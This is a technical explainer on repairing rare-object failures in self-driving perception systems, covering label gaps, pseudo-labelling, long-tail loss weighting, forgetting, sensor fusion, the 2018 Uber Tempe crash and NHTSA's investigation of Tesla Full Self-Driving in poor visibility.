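Standard datasets have many such gaps. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) estimates that the original labels missed 11.1% of visible objects in the Cityscapes validation images and 41.5% in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes areas that the original annotators deliberately marked "don't care". If we count only objects at least 40 pixels tall that new annotators identified with high agreement, the missing boxes amounted to 3.6% of the number of original boxes in Cityscapes and 2.4% in KITTI. These lower figures are more relevant to something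 as large as a trailer, although annotators probably skip an object more often if their instructions don't mention it.

Engineers can find missing labels by running a detector over the old frames and listing the boxes that match no existing label. In the 2025 KITTI study, this kind of comparison recovered hundreds of errors. Having 11 people check a proposed box took 38 seconds of combined labour, compared with 44 seconds to draw one by hand. However, even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors, so engineers should also search the old frames by text or sample image for objects the detector missed.

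Training can also automatically skip doubtful regions. *SparseDet* (2022) skips regions that the network detects as objects but that overlap no labelled box. The reason, given in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020), is that a missing label is only weak evidence that a region is background, although labels that are present are usually right. But if training skips too many regions, the network may not learn to reject things that only resemble objects, such as a picture of a truck on a billboard.

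### Automatic labels and their errors

In automatic labelling, a second network draws the boxes, which engineers call pseudo-labels. Like Motional's offline system, this network processes recordings, so it can run more slowly than the network in the car.

Liang, Su and colleagues (2024) built *AIDE*, a system that automates the whole repair of a detector, and measured the errors in its pseudo-labels. The system first searched for relevant images, which reduced the number of false boxes. OWLv2, the web-trained detector used in *FOMO-3D*, then drew the boxes, and CLIP checked the class of each one. The table gives precision, counting a box as correct if it overlapped a real object of that class by more than half.

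| Class | OWLv2 on all images | After image search | After CLIP check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 68.3% | 76.9% | 92.9% |
| Motorcyclist | 11.1% | 19.3% | 47.2% |
| Trailer | 10.9% | 12.1% | 38.2% |
| Bicyclist | 5.3% | 7.6% | 33.8% |
| Construction vehicle | 11.3% | 12.8% | 16.5% |

Even after both filters, most of the trailer boxes were wrong or badly placed. A detector can still learn from these labels if the errors vary, because they partly cancel out. Consistent errors do more damage. If the labelling network always marks bus shelters as trailers, the new detector will learn to do the same.

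Raising the confidence threshold removes false boxes but leaves more real objects unlabelled, and training then treats those objects as background. Using two thresholds is safer. For example, engineers might accept boxes that score above 0.8, treat regions below 0.2 as background, and either exclude everything in between from training or send it to people to label.

Human checkers tend to accept a suggested class when they are unsure, which introduces errors. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) found this bias in some datasets but little or none in KITTI. Having people label a sample of boxes without seeing the suggested class shows how large the bias is.

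### Giving rare examples more weight

The new examples are a small part of the training set even when they are labelled correctly, so the network still learns that trailers are rare. Engineers can counter this in several ways, but each one increases false alarms.

Suppose a training set has 9,900 background regions and 100 trailers. Suppose also that, after ordinary training, the network accurately gives pale, smooth patches a 10% probability of being trailers, so one in ten of them is a trailer. At a threshold of 0.5, the network labels none of these patches as trailers.

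Oversampling shows the network rare examples more often. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, write the probability of drawing an example of class j as

pⱼ = nⱼ^q / Σᵢ nᵢ^q

where nⱼ is the number of examples in the class. Ordinary sampling has q = 1, so trailers make up 1% of the draws. With q = ½ they make up 9%, and with q = 0 they make up half. In the last case, each trailer appears about 50 times in 10,000 draws. Repetition makes it easier for the network to memorise those 100 trailers instead of learning what trailers have in common.

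Class-balanced loss leaves the sampling alone and multiplies the error on each example by a weight. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, set the weight for a class with n examples to

w = (1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ)

The formula discounts each additional example because it is more likely to resemble one already in the set. With β = 0.999, a class counts as having at most 1,000 distinct examples, so the 9,900 background regions count as about 1,000 and the 100 trailers as about 95. Each trailer therefore gets 10.5 times the weight of a background region. Weighting by simple frequency would give it 99 times the weight, but Cui and colleagues note that frequency weighting often works poorly on real data.

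Focal loss reduces the influence of examples the network already gets right, whatever their class. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for detectors that check about 100,000 positions per image, nearly all of them background. The error on an example is

−(1 − p)^γ log p

where p is the probability given to the correct class. Suppose a half-trained network gives every region a 10% probability of "trailer". Under the standard loss, the 100 trailers contribute 18% of the total error. With γ = 2, they contribute 95%.

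Logit adjustment changes the scores instead of the training. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, replace each class score zₖ with

zₖ − τ log πₖ

where πₖ is the share of training examples in class k. With τ = 1, the trailer score rises by 4.61 and the background score by 0.01. The patch's odds of being a trailer go from 1 to 9 to 11 to 1, a probability of 92%. Engineers can also build the adjustment into training by adding τ log πₖ to each score when computing the loss, and then using the unadjusted scores on the road.

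The table shows the results of applying all four methods to the same patch. The third column gives the lowest original probability at which the network would now report a trailer, with a threshold of 0.5. The last column gives the number of false detections per real trailer among patches at that limit.

| Method | New probability for the patch | Lowest original probability reported | False detections per trailer at the limit |
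|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| Oversampling, q = ½ | 53% | 9.1% | 10 |
| Oversampling, q = 0 | 92% | 1% | 99 |
| Class-balanced loss, β = 0.999 | 54% | 8.7% | 10.5 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 31% | 50% | 1 |
| Logit adjustment, τ = 1 | 92% | 1% | 99 |

In 1,000 patches like this one, oversampling, class-balanced loss and logit adjustment would each find 100 trailers and raise 900 false alarms. None of them makes trailers easier to tell from background. Giving trailers w times the weight has the same effect as treating a missed trailer as w times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers should choose the weight based on how much harm each error would do on the road, rather than accept the ratio in the training set.

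Focal loss, by contrast, moves probabilities towards 50% without changing which class is more likely, so the number of false alarms stays the same unless engineers lower the threshold. But it makes missing labels more harmful. If a detector correctly gives an unlabelled trailer a 90% probability, training counts this as a serious error. Under the standard loss, that region has as much influence as 22 background regions that the detector gives a 90% probability of being background, but under focal loss with γ = 2, it has as much as about 1,770. *Co-mining* (2020) similarly describes unlabelled objects being mistaken for "hard negatives", the background regions a detector finds most difficult.

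The calculations in the table assume that the network's probabilities match the training data. A large network may fit every training example perfectly, and Menon and colleagues point out that weighting the loss then has little effect. Logit adjustment still works if the scores are well calibrated and the rare examples in training resemble those the network will encounter in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that a handful of examples cannot ensure this resemblance.

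Combining methods can correct for the same imbalance twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested this on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many pictures as the rarest. With logit adjustment, accuracy was 26.1% on rare classes and 62.4% on common ones. Adding oversampling raised accuracy on rare classes to 31.4% but lowered it on common classes to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%.

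A later method, *Prior2Posterior* (2024), adjusts for the class frequencies the trained network has learned, which may differ from those in the dataset. It raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points when applied to twelve earlier results.

### Retraining only the classifier

Kang and colleagues asked whether class imbalance harms the features a network learns or only its classifier, the final layer that turns features into class scores. They used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 photographs per class. They first trained the whole network with ordinary sampling. Then they froze the features, reset the classifier and retrained it briefly, drawing equally from every class.

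| Training | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary sampling | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Whole network, equal sampling | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Ordinary sampling, then classifier alone | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary sampling, then whole network again | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |

Retraining only the classifier gave the best results on rare classes. The network had apparently learned useful features for these classes during ordinary training, but the classifier was not using them. Retraining the whole network with equal sampling was worse for every group, perhaps because it fitted the features to a few repeated photographs.

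The overall score overstates how accurate the method would be on a road, however, because the test set has equal numbers of every class. If 99% of the objects on a road belonged to common classes and 1% to rare ones, accuracy would fall from 65.3% to 61.2%. Freezing the features also works only if they already distinguish the object. If a trailer's blank side and an overcast sky produce almost the same features, no classifier can reliably separate them, and engineers have to retrain the earlier layers as well.

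### AIDE, an automated repair loop

AIDE combines searching, labelling, retraining and checking in one loop. It starts with Faster R-CNN, trained on six driving datasets, and has four steps:

1. A captioning model describes the objects in each image, and software compares the descriptions with the detector's list of classes. If "motorcyclist" appears in a caption but not on the list, AIDE treats it as a missing class.
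2. BLIP-2, a vision-language model, ranks stored images by how well they match the name of the class. The threshold is low enough to select at least 1% of the collection.
3. OWLv2 draws boxes around the new objects. CLIP checks an enlarged crop of each box, because the surroundings help to identify the object. The existing detector labels the known classes, and AIDE then retrains it on both sets of boxes.
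4. ChatGPT writes descriptions of varied scenes containing the object, and BLIP-2 finds matching images. People check the new detector's boxes in these images and can correct them for another round of training.

To test the loop, Liang and colleagues withheld the labels of five classes, so that the detector had to learn them as if they were new. The table gives average precision. The last column shows results with a larger collection of unlabelled images, including frames from the Waymo and BDD100K datasets.

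| Class | OWLv2 | AIDE | AIDE, more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclist | 4.0 | 8.4 | 13.4 |
| Bicyclist | 0.9 | 11.9 | 18.4 |
| Construction vehicle | 4.7 | 5.7 | 19.7 |
| Trailer | 3.6 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Traffic cone | 35.3 | 30.7 | 36.1 |
| Average | 9.7 | 12.0 | 19.8 |

On known classes, AIDE scored 26.6, which was 8.7 points higher than OWLv2 but 3.3 points lower than the detector before retraining. Checking and correcting ten images chosen using written scene descriptions raised the average score on new classes from 12.0 to 14.2. Choosing the ten by the detector's uncertainty gave 13.1, and choosing them at random gave 12.7, so the descriptions helped only slightly.

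The version with more images cost $2.40 to label and train, and came fairly close to the 24.1 scored by a detector trained on human labels. Human labelling is expensive partly because the objects are hard to find. *AIDE* estimates that an annotator would have to look through 874 images to find 50 that contain a given new class, at a cost of $43.70.

Still, an average precision of 19.8 is far too low for a car to rely on. Trailers and traffic cones are common on real roads, so hiding their labels tests whether AIDE can learn a new class, but not whether it can find an object that appears once in a million frames. The captioning model may also invent objects, and Liang and colleagues recommend keeping some human oversight.

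New tools have improved individual steps since 2024. NARADIO did better than BLIP-2 in the *SearchAD* tests of text search, so replacing BLIP-2 with NARADIO would probably find more useful images. *M4World* can generate examples when the image collection has almost none. Mobileye's Meteor looks for the cause of a failure within a known class, whereas AIDE looks only for classes missing from the list. These results come from separate tests, so they don't show how well a loop combining all the new tools would work.

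### Forgetting and how to limit it

Training an existing network only on new examples changes weights that the network also uses for familiar objects. Nothing in the new data corrects the resulting errors, so performance on the old classes falls. In AIDE, leaving out the automatic labels for known classes reduced average precision on those classes to 1.58. Much of that drop probably came from the missing labels, since training treated every car and pedestrian in the new images as background.

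The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. The combined loss is

L = (1 − λ)L_new + λL_old

where λ is the share given to old data. Suppose engineers have 1,000 new images and 100,000 old ones, and each training step uses 4 new and 12 old images. After 3,000 steps, the network has processed each new image 12 times on average, but has drawn only 36,000 old images. The old sample should include familiar scenes of many kinds and every edge case that engineers have already repaired, so that a fix for trailers does not undo last month's fix for strollers. Its labels need the same check for missing trailers as the rest of the old data.

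If engineers no longer have the old images, they can use the old network to label familiar objects in the new images, as AIDE does. The retrained network then keeps the old network's errors as well as its abilities, but only for the kinds of scene that the new images contain.

Large pretrained models can lose more abilities in retraining, because they learned much of what they recognise from web images that driving datasets don't include. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* measured this loss in vision-language models that other teams had fine-tuned for driving. The researchers ranked about 200,000 scenes from 15 sources by how rare their contents were, checked the rarest 1.25% by hand, and kept 1,000 images, with rare objects such as geese and a ship.

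Each model described the images, and a language model compared its descriptions with a list of objects worth noticing. An object scored 1 if the description clearly included it, 0.5 if the mention was vague, and 0 otherwise. Retention is a fine-tuned model's average score divided by the original model's. For the public driving models, it ranged from 30% to 74%. RecogDrive, the best of them, sometimes missed kerbs and rocks that the model it was fine-tuned from had recognised.

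The team then compared ways of fine-tuning one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Version | Rare objects noticed | Retention | Score on traffic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.8 | – | 28.7 |
| All weights retrained | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Several LoRA modules, chosen by scene | 27.4 | 74.4% | 35.0 |
| The same, with learned prompts | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 |

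Because LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, engineers can remove its correction and recover the old model exactly. But while the correction is active, it affects every image, including familiar ones. Here it caused as much forgetting as retraining all the weights, and the model's answers to traffic questions got worse.

The best version, the Drive Expert Adapter, also leaves the original weights frozen. It has several LoRA modules for different conditions, and a small network selects which to use based on cues such as visibility and traffic density. It also puts learned prompts before the question, which are lists of numbers selected to suit the type of question. With another team's training data, it retained 76.0% instead of 79.0%, so the data mattered too, though less than the method.

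Even this version detected fewer rare objects than the original model. Some of the loss may come from a change in what the model includes in its answers. A model trained to give short answers about driving may leave a rock out of its description even if its internal features still represent the rock. The cause makes little difference to a car whose planner depends on the description, but it affects the repair, because changing the prompt might recover the rock without retraining. The paper lists replay among existing remedies for forgetting but does not test it.

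### Signs of a bad retrain

Phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, is the most dangerous sign of overcorrection. Edge-case test sets rarely reveal it, because nearly every image in them contains a real obstacle. Engineers should run the old and new networks on many hours of ordinary driving and look at every obstacle that only the new one reports. If most are shadows, bridges or pale walls, the rare class probably has too much weight or too many false labels.

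When retraining raises recall but lowers precision, engineers should compare the old and new detectors at the same precision to see whether the network has improved. Suppose the old detector had 60% recall and 90% precision on trailers, and the new one has 75% recall and 60% precision. Engineers can lower the old detector's threshold until its precision is also 60%. If its recall is then 75%, changing the threshold would have achieved the same result as retraining. If its recall is only 65%, the new network is better at telling trailers from other things, and raising its threshold may recover some of the lost precision.

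A network may also succeed only on near-copies of its training frames. The nuImages dataset, which AIDE searched, has 13 frames per scene, half a second apart, and AIDE did not remove near-duplicates. Engineers should measure recall again on trailers filmed on other days, in other places and from other vehicles. If recall drops from 95% to 40%, the network has learned particular trailers, and showing it the same frames more often will worsen the problem.

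## When to change the sensors or outputs instead of adding data

No number of labelled images can teach a network to distinguish scenes that look the same to its camera. Suppose 1,000 images of a foggy road are practically identical, and one of them hides a stopped car. A network can do no better than give each image a 0.1% probability of containing a car. A million more images like these would only make that figure more accurate. Engineers have to add a sensor that works in fog, or make the self-driving car drive more slowly.

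Adding images also helps little if the software had the information it needed and discarded it, as happened in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### How changing labels hid a pedestrian's path

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system recorded no sensor failures, and radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

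Uber's software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and treated the object as new.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and the left lane |
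| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

To calculate a velocity from positions, software needs at least two of them:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Each time the software changed the woman's class, it was left with only one position for her. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved about 3.6 metres between the first "other" label and the first "bicycle" label. Lidar normally measures position to within a few centimetres, so the software could easily have worked out her direction if it had kept the earlier positions.

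A stable label might not have saved her either. The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It could have used her movement to predict that she would cross only if it had steadily labelled her a "pedestrian", and it never gave her that label.

Unlike an ordinary detector, Uber's system had an output for unknown objects, but its path prediction treated them as stationary. Adding such an output therefore fixes the problem only if the software that plans the car's path also responds to it sensibly.

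The car could have stopped without emergency braking if it had reacted earlier. Uber limited ordinary braking to 7 metres per second squared, increasing by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, stopping from 44.6 mph takes about 42 metres. The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact when the software first predicted that the "bicycle" would continue along the left lane. By the time the software detected the danger, 22 metres remained. It then waited another second before braking, a delay Uber had added to prevent hard braking for false alarms.

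After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original impact. But the new version labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres, so the simulation doesn't show whether keeping her earlier positions would have been enough. Replaying the original sequence of labels through the new path prediction would have tested that.

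More pictures of people pushing bicycles might have stabilised the label in this case. The next unfamiliar object would have caused the same resets.

### Predicting which space is filled

Occupancy prediction makes braking less dependent on the label. The network divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates whether each one is filled and with what. The 2025 survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* notes that voxels preserve more of an object's shape than a box does.

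Suppose the network gives a voxel in the car's path a 30% probability of being part of a truck, 25% for a wall, 25% for some other object and 20% for empty space. A rule that requires 50% for a single class reports nothing. But

P(occupied) = 1 − P(empty) = 80%

so the car can start braking before it has settled on a name.

Much of the training data can come from lidar instead of annotators. Software combines lidar points from several moments, then marks voxels that contain points as filled and voxels that a beam passed through as empty. This correctly labels a mattress as filled space even if the dataset has no class for mattresses. Space that no beam reached is unknown, and the Occ3D datasets record which voxels were visible so that training need not treat hidden space as empty.

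The height that the software checks also matters. The underside of the trailer at Delray Beach was 1.10 metres above the road. With voxels 0.4 metres high, the two lowest layers beneath it would be empty, but a car 1.44 metres tall would also pass through the next two layers, which the trailer partly fills. Software would find the obstacle if it checked the whole height of the car, but not if it checked only the road surface.

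The network still has to learn what filled space looks like. Cao and Behnke (2025) note in *OC-SOP* that camera-based methods rely mainly on local features and do worse on moving objects in the foreground. Such a method might mark the middle of a blank trailer as empty. Cao and Behnke add information from an object detector, so recognising whole objects still helps. *$M^2$-Occ* (2026) found that existing methods also fail when one of the car's cameras stops supplying images. Other systems, such as *REOcc* (2025), add radar.

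Occupancy also isn't enough to determine how the car should respond. Steam and plastic bags fill space without being dangerous, and a voxel filled at one moment doesn't show where the object is going. The car still needs motion tracking and some form of recognition.

### Open-vocabulary detectors and language models

An open-vocabulary detector compares image regions with typed phrases, so it can name objects that were not on a fixed list of classes. For example, engineers can add "horse trailer" by typing it.

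The result for one phrase can depend on what other phrases engineers type. With CLIP, software usually multiplies the similarity scores by about 100 and applies softmax. If a region scores 0.31 for "truck", 0.29 for "trailer" and 0.28 for "wall", the probability of "truck" is 84%. If someone adds "building", and the same region scores 0.33 for it, "building" gets 86% and "truck" falls to 12%. Scoring each phrase separately avoids this, but then engineers have to choose a threshold for every phrase.

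OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, improved *FOMO-3D*'s detection of rare objects, but the combined system was too slow for a moving car. Such detectors are therefore easier to use for labelling recordings than for emergency braking.

Vision-language models can also work out what an odd scene means for the driver. In December 2025, Waymo described a design in which a fast network combines the sensor data and a slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a car is on fire and the lane beside it may be empty. Occupancy alone gives no reason to avoid that lane, but the slower model can suggest another lane or a different route.

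NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) generates a short explanation of the scene along with the car's planned path. NVIDIA reported that its planning accuracy in difficult cases was up to 12% better than that of a version that produced only a path. The reported delay in a test vehicle was 99 milliseconds, in which a car at 74 mph travels 3.3 metres. If a larger model took two seconds, the car would travel 66 metres, so it would need a faster system to brake for obstacles in the meantime.

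*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* found that training these models for driving can also erase some of the knowledge that makes them useful. A language model that receives only camera images cannot reason about a car that fog hides from the camera.

### What radar and lidar add

Radar and lidar don't depend on lighting or surface texture, which makes them useful for detecting the blank side of a trailer. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and vertically, which is 0.31 metres at a distance of 90 metres. About 500 of them would hit the side of a 53-foot trailer, whether or not it had any lettering. A tyre lying flat at the same distance might return two points or none.

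Radar resolves much less detail. The width of its beam, in radians, is roughly

θ = λ / D

where λ is the wavelength and D is the size of the antenna. Car radars typically use waves about 3.9 millimetres long. An antenna two centimetres high therefore has a vertical beam width of about 0.2 radians, or 17.5 metres at a distance of 90 metres. A stopped truck and the bridge above it fall into the same beam, and their speeds don't distinguish them either. With an antenna ten centimetres high, the beam is 3.5 metres high at that distance, and the radar has a better chance of telling them apart.

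| Condition | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Depends on headlights and street lighting | Works normally | Works normally |
| Sun glare | Parts of the image may saturate | Works normally | Some added noise |
| Fog, dust or smoke | Loses contrast | Usually loses little signal | Loses signal, and may detect the cloud as an object |
| Stationary object | No special difficulty | Hard to separate from signs and bridges | No special difficulty |
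| Glass | May show what is behind it or a reflection | May return a weak or misleading signal | Beam may pass through or bounce away |

Lidar is a weaker remedy for fog than people might expect. If V is the distance at which fog reduces a dark object's contrast to 2%, the share of contrast left at distance d is

exp(−3.9d / V)

For a typical lidar, the exponent in the loss formula is about twice as large, because the light travels to the object and back. When the visibility V is 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 14% of its contrast in a camera image, but its lidar return is 2% as strong as in clear air. Radar waves are hundreds of times longer than a typical fog droplet and pass through fog with little loss.

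Smoke can make a sensor report a solid object where there is none, and the robotaxi company Zoox has had a recall involving smoke. Adding a sensor therefore brings new edge cases, which engineers have to collect and test like any others.

### When sensors have to agree

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the software combines the two sensors' results. In the nuScenes comparison of camera and lidar detectors by Cao, Jaber and colleagues, the camera detector found 49.4% of trucks and the lidar detector found 70.7%.

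| Rule for reporting a truck | Trucks found | If the two detectors' misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector is enough | 73.6% | 85.2% |
| Both must agree | 46.5% | 34.9% |

Requiring both detectors to agree finds fewer trucks than using the camera alone. Accepting a detection from either one finds many more, but also accepts the false alarms of both. The last column shows that the detectors tended to miss the same trucks, probably because distance and obstruction affect both. Engineers who assume the misses are unrelated will overestimate how much safety a second sensor adds.

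In the two Florida trailer crashes, the car would brake for an obstacle like the trailer only if the radar also detected it. Such a rule prevents braking for shadows, but it can also prevent braking for objects that radar often misses.

A better method gives each sensor's report, or silence, a weight that depends on the situation. By Bayes' rule, a radar that detects nothing changes the odds of a truck as follows:

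new odds = old odds × P(silence if there is a truck) / P(silence if there is no truck)

Suppose the camera network gives an 80% probability of a truck, and the radar reports a truck 1% of the time when none is there. If the radar detects 99% of trucks driving ahead in the same lane, a missing radar detection lowers the probability to about 4%. But if it detects only 30% of trucks crossing the road, a missing detection lowers the probability only to 74%. Software that applied the 99% rate to a crossing truck would dismiss a correct camera detection.

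### The argument over camera-only driving

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the decision in messages published by Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert. He said that radar "actually reduces signal/noise" now that vision is so good, and that the probability of safety would be "higher with pure vision than vision+radar". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) also quotes him conceding in the same exchange that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He objected that no such radar existed at the time.

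The trailer crash at Delray Beach is good evidence for his concern about ordinary radar, because the radar never confirmed a truck that the camera had recorded. The Tempe crash shows that a car with three types of sensor can still fail to use what they detect. Neither crash shows that removing radar makes a car safer, because the software could have combined the sensor data better. If the software has accurate reliability estimates for each sensor in each situation, an extra sensor should not make its decisions worse. The practical dispute is over whether engineers can measure that reliability well enough, and whether the benefit justifies the cost.

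Tesla said in 2025 that "direct photon-counting" had eliminated its cameras' weakness in glare, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The name suggests that the software uses raw sensor values, which can preserve detail that ordinary image processing removes. This method could not recover detail from a pixel that had already reached its maximum value, or let the cameras see through fog.

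Lambert argues for several sensors. He disputes Musk's point about availability, writing that "High-resolution imaging radar is everywhere". He also reports that Tesla engineers warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls the camera-only system "essentially blind" in glare, fog or dust.

The best evidence for changing the sensors is the federal investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, because it includes crashes in which the cars missed a vehicle ahead. Car radar is best at detecting moving vehicles ahead. However, the investigation has not compared crash rates for similar cars with and without radar, so it does not show how many crashes radar would have prevented. The case for radar is strong in fog and dust but much weaker for objects that cameras record clearly and networks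 mislabel.

### The investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

A car can also detect that its vision has deteriorated, then slow down or warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's software does this soon enough. The agency started with four crashes, listed in its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. One person died and another was injured. The agency is examining six more incidents that may be related.

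NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the software either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no warning until just before impact. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

On June 28, 2024, Tesla began developing an update to improve how its system detects poor visibility, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying relevant crashes, so NHTSA suspects under-reporting.

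Some of the cameras' problems may be mechanical. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes condensation inside the camera housings, which the software does not always detect. Labelled images might help the software recognise a fogged lens but would not remove the condensation.

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. It also asked how many training examples showed fog, glare and dust, and how often the detection software was right and wrong. The answers could help distinguish a shortage of training examples from a limit of the cameras.

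NHTSA also asks about the balance between missed warnings and false ones. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants any studies behind that change. It also wants details of updates since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, including whether they caused more misses. Another request covers everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. Lambert infers from the title that the document shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but its contents are not public.

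Tesla had until August 12 to reply and faced fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it didn't answer fully. As of December 5, 2026, there was no public reply and no recall, and NHTSA had not announced an end to the investigation. Electrek says the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which here would mean by September 2027.

### Limiting where and how fast the car drives

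If better sensors are unavailable, engineers can narrow the operational design domain. A car that can detect obstacles only at distance D has to be able to stop within it:

vt + v² / 2a ≤ D

v is the car's speed, a is its deceleration and t is the reaction time. The table uses a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds for software or 2.5 seconds for a driver who has to notice a warning and take over.

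| Detection distance | Highest speed if the software brakes | Highest speed if the driver takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 76 mph | 53 mph |
| 50 m | 52 mph | 32 mph |
| 20 m | 30 mph | 15 mph |

All of these speeds would be lower on a wet road. The table also assumes the warning comes when the obstacle is still at the full detection distance. If the warning comes immediately before impact, no speed is safe for a driver relying on it.

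Limits work best when the software enforces them. Uber's test cars could drive themselves only on mapped routes, but the operators had to observe the ban on testing in heavy rain and snow. After the Tempe crash, Uber restricted testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and lowered the top speed from 45 to 25 mph. The lower speed cuts the braking distance from 29 to 9 metres at full braking of 7 metres per second squared. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at 25 mph after it removed the one-second delay, but this doesn't show what would happen at 45 mph.

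Drivers also need to know the system's limits. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. One is a Tesla post saying the software "can drive in whiteout conditions".

Restricting when a system can operate can make it much less useful. A robotaxi company may lose only a few hours of service a month by excluding thick fog, but excluding all driving when the sun is low would stop its cars on many clear mornings. Slowing down only when the detection distance falls preserves more service, but it requires a reliable estimate of that distance. Radar can help check the estimate. If radar tracks a car 60 metres ahead that the camera network cannot find, the software should set its estimate for the cameras below 60 metres.

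### Choosing a remedy from the recordings

Engineers should base the decision on what the sensors recorded while the car could still have avoided the crash. A car that needs 68 metres to stop can't stop in time if a trailer only becomes obvious at 20 metres.

| What the recordings show at that distance | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The camera image contains the object, but the network missed it | Better labels or more examples, possibly with an occupancy output |
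| The network detected the object, but later software dismissed it | Change the tracking, the planning or the rule for combining sensors |
| The image doesn't contain enough information, but another type of sensor would | Add that sensor, or restrict driving until it is available |
| No practical sensor would detect the object in time | Lower the speed or exclude those conditions |

People can't always tell whether an image contains enough information, because a network may be able to detect an object that they cannot find in the same frames. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a dark car 90 metres away may differ from its surroundings by only six brightness levels out of 255. A person could easily overlook it, but if the camera's random noise is four levels per pixel, averaging over 400 pixels reduces the noise to 0.2 levels.

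When it is unclear whether more data would help, engineers can train a network on 1,000 similar frames, half with the object and half without, test it on frames from other days, and then repeat the test with 10,000 training frames. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, more data may still help. If it stays near 50% both times, and the same network learns the task in clear weather, they should stop collecting images and change the sensor or the operating limits.

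## Checking that a fix works, before and after release

Retraining nearly always improves a network's score on the failure that prompted it. Before release, engineers have to check that the improvement extends to examples new to the network, and that the rest of the car's software responds properly. Even good tests miss faults that appear once in thousands of encounters, so engineers have to keep checking on the road after release.

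### Holding out rare cases by place and date

Engineers should set aside their test examples before they retrain. A strict test holds out whole places and periods. For instance, engineers might train on side-on trailers filmed in Texas before June and test on side-on trailers filmed in Georgia after June. Keeping all recordings of one event in the same set is not enough, because trailers filmed at one depot in the same week still share light, background and often paint.

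Holding out sites for testing leaves fewer of the scarce examples for training. If a search has found 150 trailers at 30 sites, holding out ten sites removes about a third of the trailers. Engineers can instead divide the sites into five groups and train five networks, each without one of the groups. They test each network on the group it did not train on, so every trailer is tested once. They can then train the version for the cars on all 150 trailers and use trailers recorded later for a final check.

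A trailer repair needs several test sets, because each can reveal a different problem.

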